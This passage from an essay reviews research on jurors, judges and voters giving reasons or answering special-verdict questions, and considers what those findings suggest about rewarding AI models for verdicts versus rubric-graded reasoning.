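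This does not prove that they had no good reason. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and on Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry Finn acted for a good reason that he could not put into words. Some participants may also have doubted that incest could be as harmless as the story implied. Still, the study shows that people can hold a firm moral verdict that does not depend on the reasons they give for it, and models sometimes seem to do the same.

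Asking people for reasons before they give a verdict may be too late, because they start to favor one side while hearing the evidence. In mock trials by Carlson and Russo, jurors interpreted new evidence to suit the verdict they already favored, even after being warned not to. They did this more when they were more confident.

Other people can correct some of these mistakes. Phoebe Ellsworth found that mock jurors usually corrected one another's mistakes about the facts of a case, but usually left mistakes about the law uncorrected. If AI graders are similar, they will catch the false claim that Dana "didn't feel like going in" more reliably than a bad principle about promises.

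### Jurors who gave reasons or answered questions

*Diverging Decisions?* (2025) made the comparison of verdict types that Burd and Hans had found missing. In its first experiment, 267 people read about a maid who sued her former employer for defamation. He had implied that she stole jewelry that later turned up in his home, and he had repeated the accusation to someone who might have hired her.

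In one experiment, one group gave only a verdict. Two others also wrote down reasons for each side, one group before giving a verdict and the other after. Their verdicts were much like the first group's, and they reported no more effort or confidence. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, especially for the group that wrote reasons first.

The fourth group gave a special verdict by answering four yes-or-no questions, and these people favored the employer far more often. The maid could win only if all four answers went her way:

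| Question | Answers in the maid's favor |
| --- | --- |
| Did he make a defamatory statement about her? | 68% |
| Did it injure her? | 68% |
| Did he act with malice or reckless disregard? | 49% |
| Did he prove that the statement was true? | 83% |

At most 49% of this group could have found for her, and if the answers were independent, only about 19% would have. Across all four groups, 66% found for her. People who give an overall verdict apparently don't apply every element as strictly as a form requires.

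Because the evidence in the case was roughly balanced, the experiment can't show which group judged better. It does show a problem with rewarding a model for its answers to separate questions about Dana and having a program work out the verdict. Labelers who judge her case as a whole may reach verdicts that conflict with their own answers to the separate questions. A developer would have to collect labels in the same form that the reward uses, and would still have to decide which form to trust.

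In 1990, however, Wiggins and Breckler had used a version of the same case and found that special and general verdicts favored the maid about equally often. According to Burd and Hans, people who gave special verdicts understood the burden of proof better but were less confident. In the second experiment in *Diverging Decisions?*, 49 mock juries heard a longer trial and deliberated. Juries that answered the four questions and explained their answers were again less likely to find for the plaintiff than juries that gave a general verdict. Because the same juries did both, the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the questions.

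Splitting up a case could also make people worse at weighing the evidence. Many researchers think that jurors decide by fitting the evidence into a story. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that mock jurors' verdicts matched the weight of the evidence better when they heard the evidence in story order than when they heard it issue by issue. But jurors also falsely remembered hearing evidence that fitted their story.

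American judges have worried that asking jurors detailed questions in criminal cases will lead them to convict. In 1969, an appeals court warned that the easiest way to reach a guilty verdict was to approach it step by step. In *What's So Special About General Verdicts?*, Sood pointed out that nobody had tested this and proposed experiments. *Diverging Decisions?* reports that in one of Sood's later experiments, people who answered a series of questions before giving a verdict acquitted more often, though they understood the law no better. In another, about a mercy killing, the questions made people less likely to convict a Christian defendant of a lesser crime, but not a Muslim defendant.

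### Open-ended reasons and a required method

Whether giving reasons improves judgment may depend on the bias. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) asked a large sample of Americans to consider a $15 billion highway bill. Support was 29.7 percentage points higher when the researchers attributed the bill to a person's own party instead of the other one. Having people explain their view in a few sentences before choosing barely changed this gap.

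Other people had to estimate the value of saving half an hour on a trip, multiply it by the number of trips, and subtract the cost. They were free to ignore the result. The exercise reduced the gap to 18.8 points. The benefit seems to have come from attempting the calculation, whether or not people did it correctly.

Giving reasons helped more in a second scenario. People normally supported a crop insurance scheme about equally whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500, but those who had to explain themselves paid more attention to the number. The difference in support grew by about 10 points, though this was only borderline significant. In a third scenario, people took more risks when the researchers described the options as losses instead of gains, and giving reasons had no clear effect on this. That conflicts with a 1997 study by Sieck and Yates, cited by Liu, which found that writing out their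 thinking made people less susceptible to such wording.

Chen and Libgober suggest that giving open-ended reasons can help people check a gut reaction, but is less useful when a bias distorts how they evaluate information. This would explain why writing reasons helped Liu's judges with the bribe but did not help Americans with the highway bill. If models are similar, a rubric that requires specific steps, such as considering how Dana's silence affected her colleagues, might help more than an instruction to reason carefully. But a rubric rewards text that appears to follow a method, whereas people in this experiment had to follow one.

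Thinking about reasons can also make choices worse. Liu cites a 1991 study by Wilson and Schooler as evidence that deliberation can leave people less satisfied with their choices, and other research in which it harmed aesthetic judgments. Liu sets these findings aside because judging a legal case is an analytical task. But some moral questions may be less analytical and, if Haidt is right about intuition, closer to matters of taste.

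### Answering for results or for method

A person who has to give reasons must think them through and may have to answer for them. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that people expect both writing reasons and being accountable for them to make judges deliberate more and follow the law more closely.

Liu tried to test the effect of an audience separately by telling some judges that law students would discuss their decisions and reasoning. This had no clear effect, perhaps because the judges remained anonymous and had little to lose. Liu also cites a 1998 study by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock in which having to explain a decision reduced the influence of irrelevant emotions, which the researchers attributed to a stronger sense of accountability. However, a 2004 study by Norton and colleagues found that having to give reasons does not always help.

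People can be held accountable for their results or for their method. Rewarding only verdicts resembles accountability for results, while rewarding a chain of thought with a rubric resembles accountability for method. None of the experiments described here compared the two, since none rewarded participants for reaching the right verdict or for reasoning well.

Even a direct comparison in people would be an uncertain guide to training, because people learn from far fewer cases. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 80%. Over ten cases, the second will do at least as well as the first about 38% of the time, so someone looking only at results could easily choose the worse judge. Over 1,000 cases, this would almost never happen. A developer can train a model on thousands of cases, so luck matters less than for a judge, but biased labels and shortcuts remain a problem.

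People and models also respond to rewards differently. A judge whose ruling is overturned on appeal can work out what went wrong, or decide that the appeal court was mistaken. A model trained with GRPO can do neither, because the update makes every part of a low-scoring answer less likely.

### When models have to give reasons

Models may not respond to a request for reasons as people do. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice. The comparison covered six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. Unlike the people, the models decided much the same way when they had to give reasons.

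The models were also worse at balancing competing considerations. People weighed law against justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do what was just. The models were more consistent than people, but consistency is less valuable if it comes from ignoring a relevant consideration.

The experiments used older models and changed only their instructions, not their training. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that what helped Liu's judges will help a model. Writing reasons may have helped the judges by making them question their first reaction to a corrupt official. A model that writes reasons to fit its instructions may never question its first answer, and rewarding it for matching the label encourages this questioning only when the first answer is often wrong.
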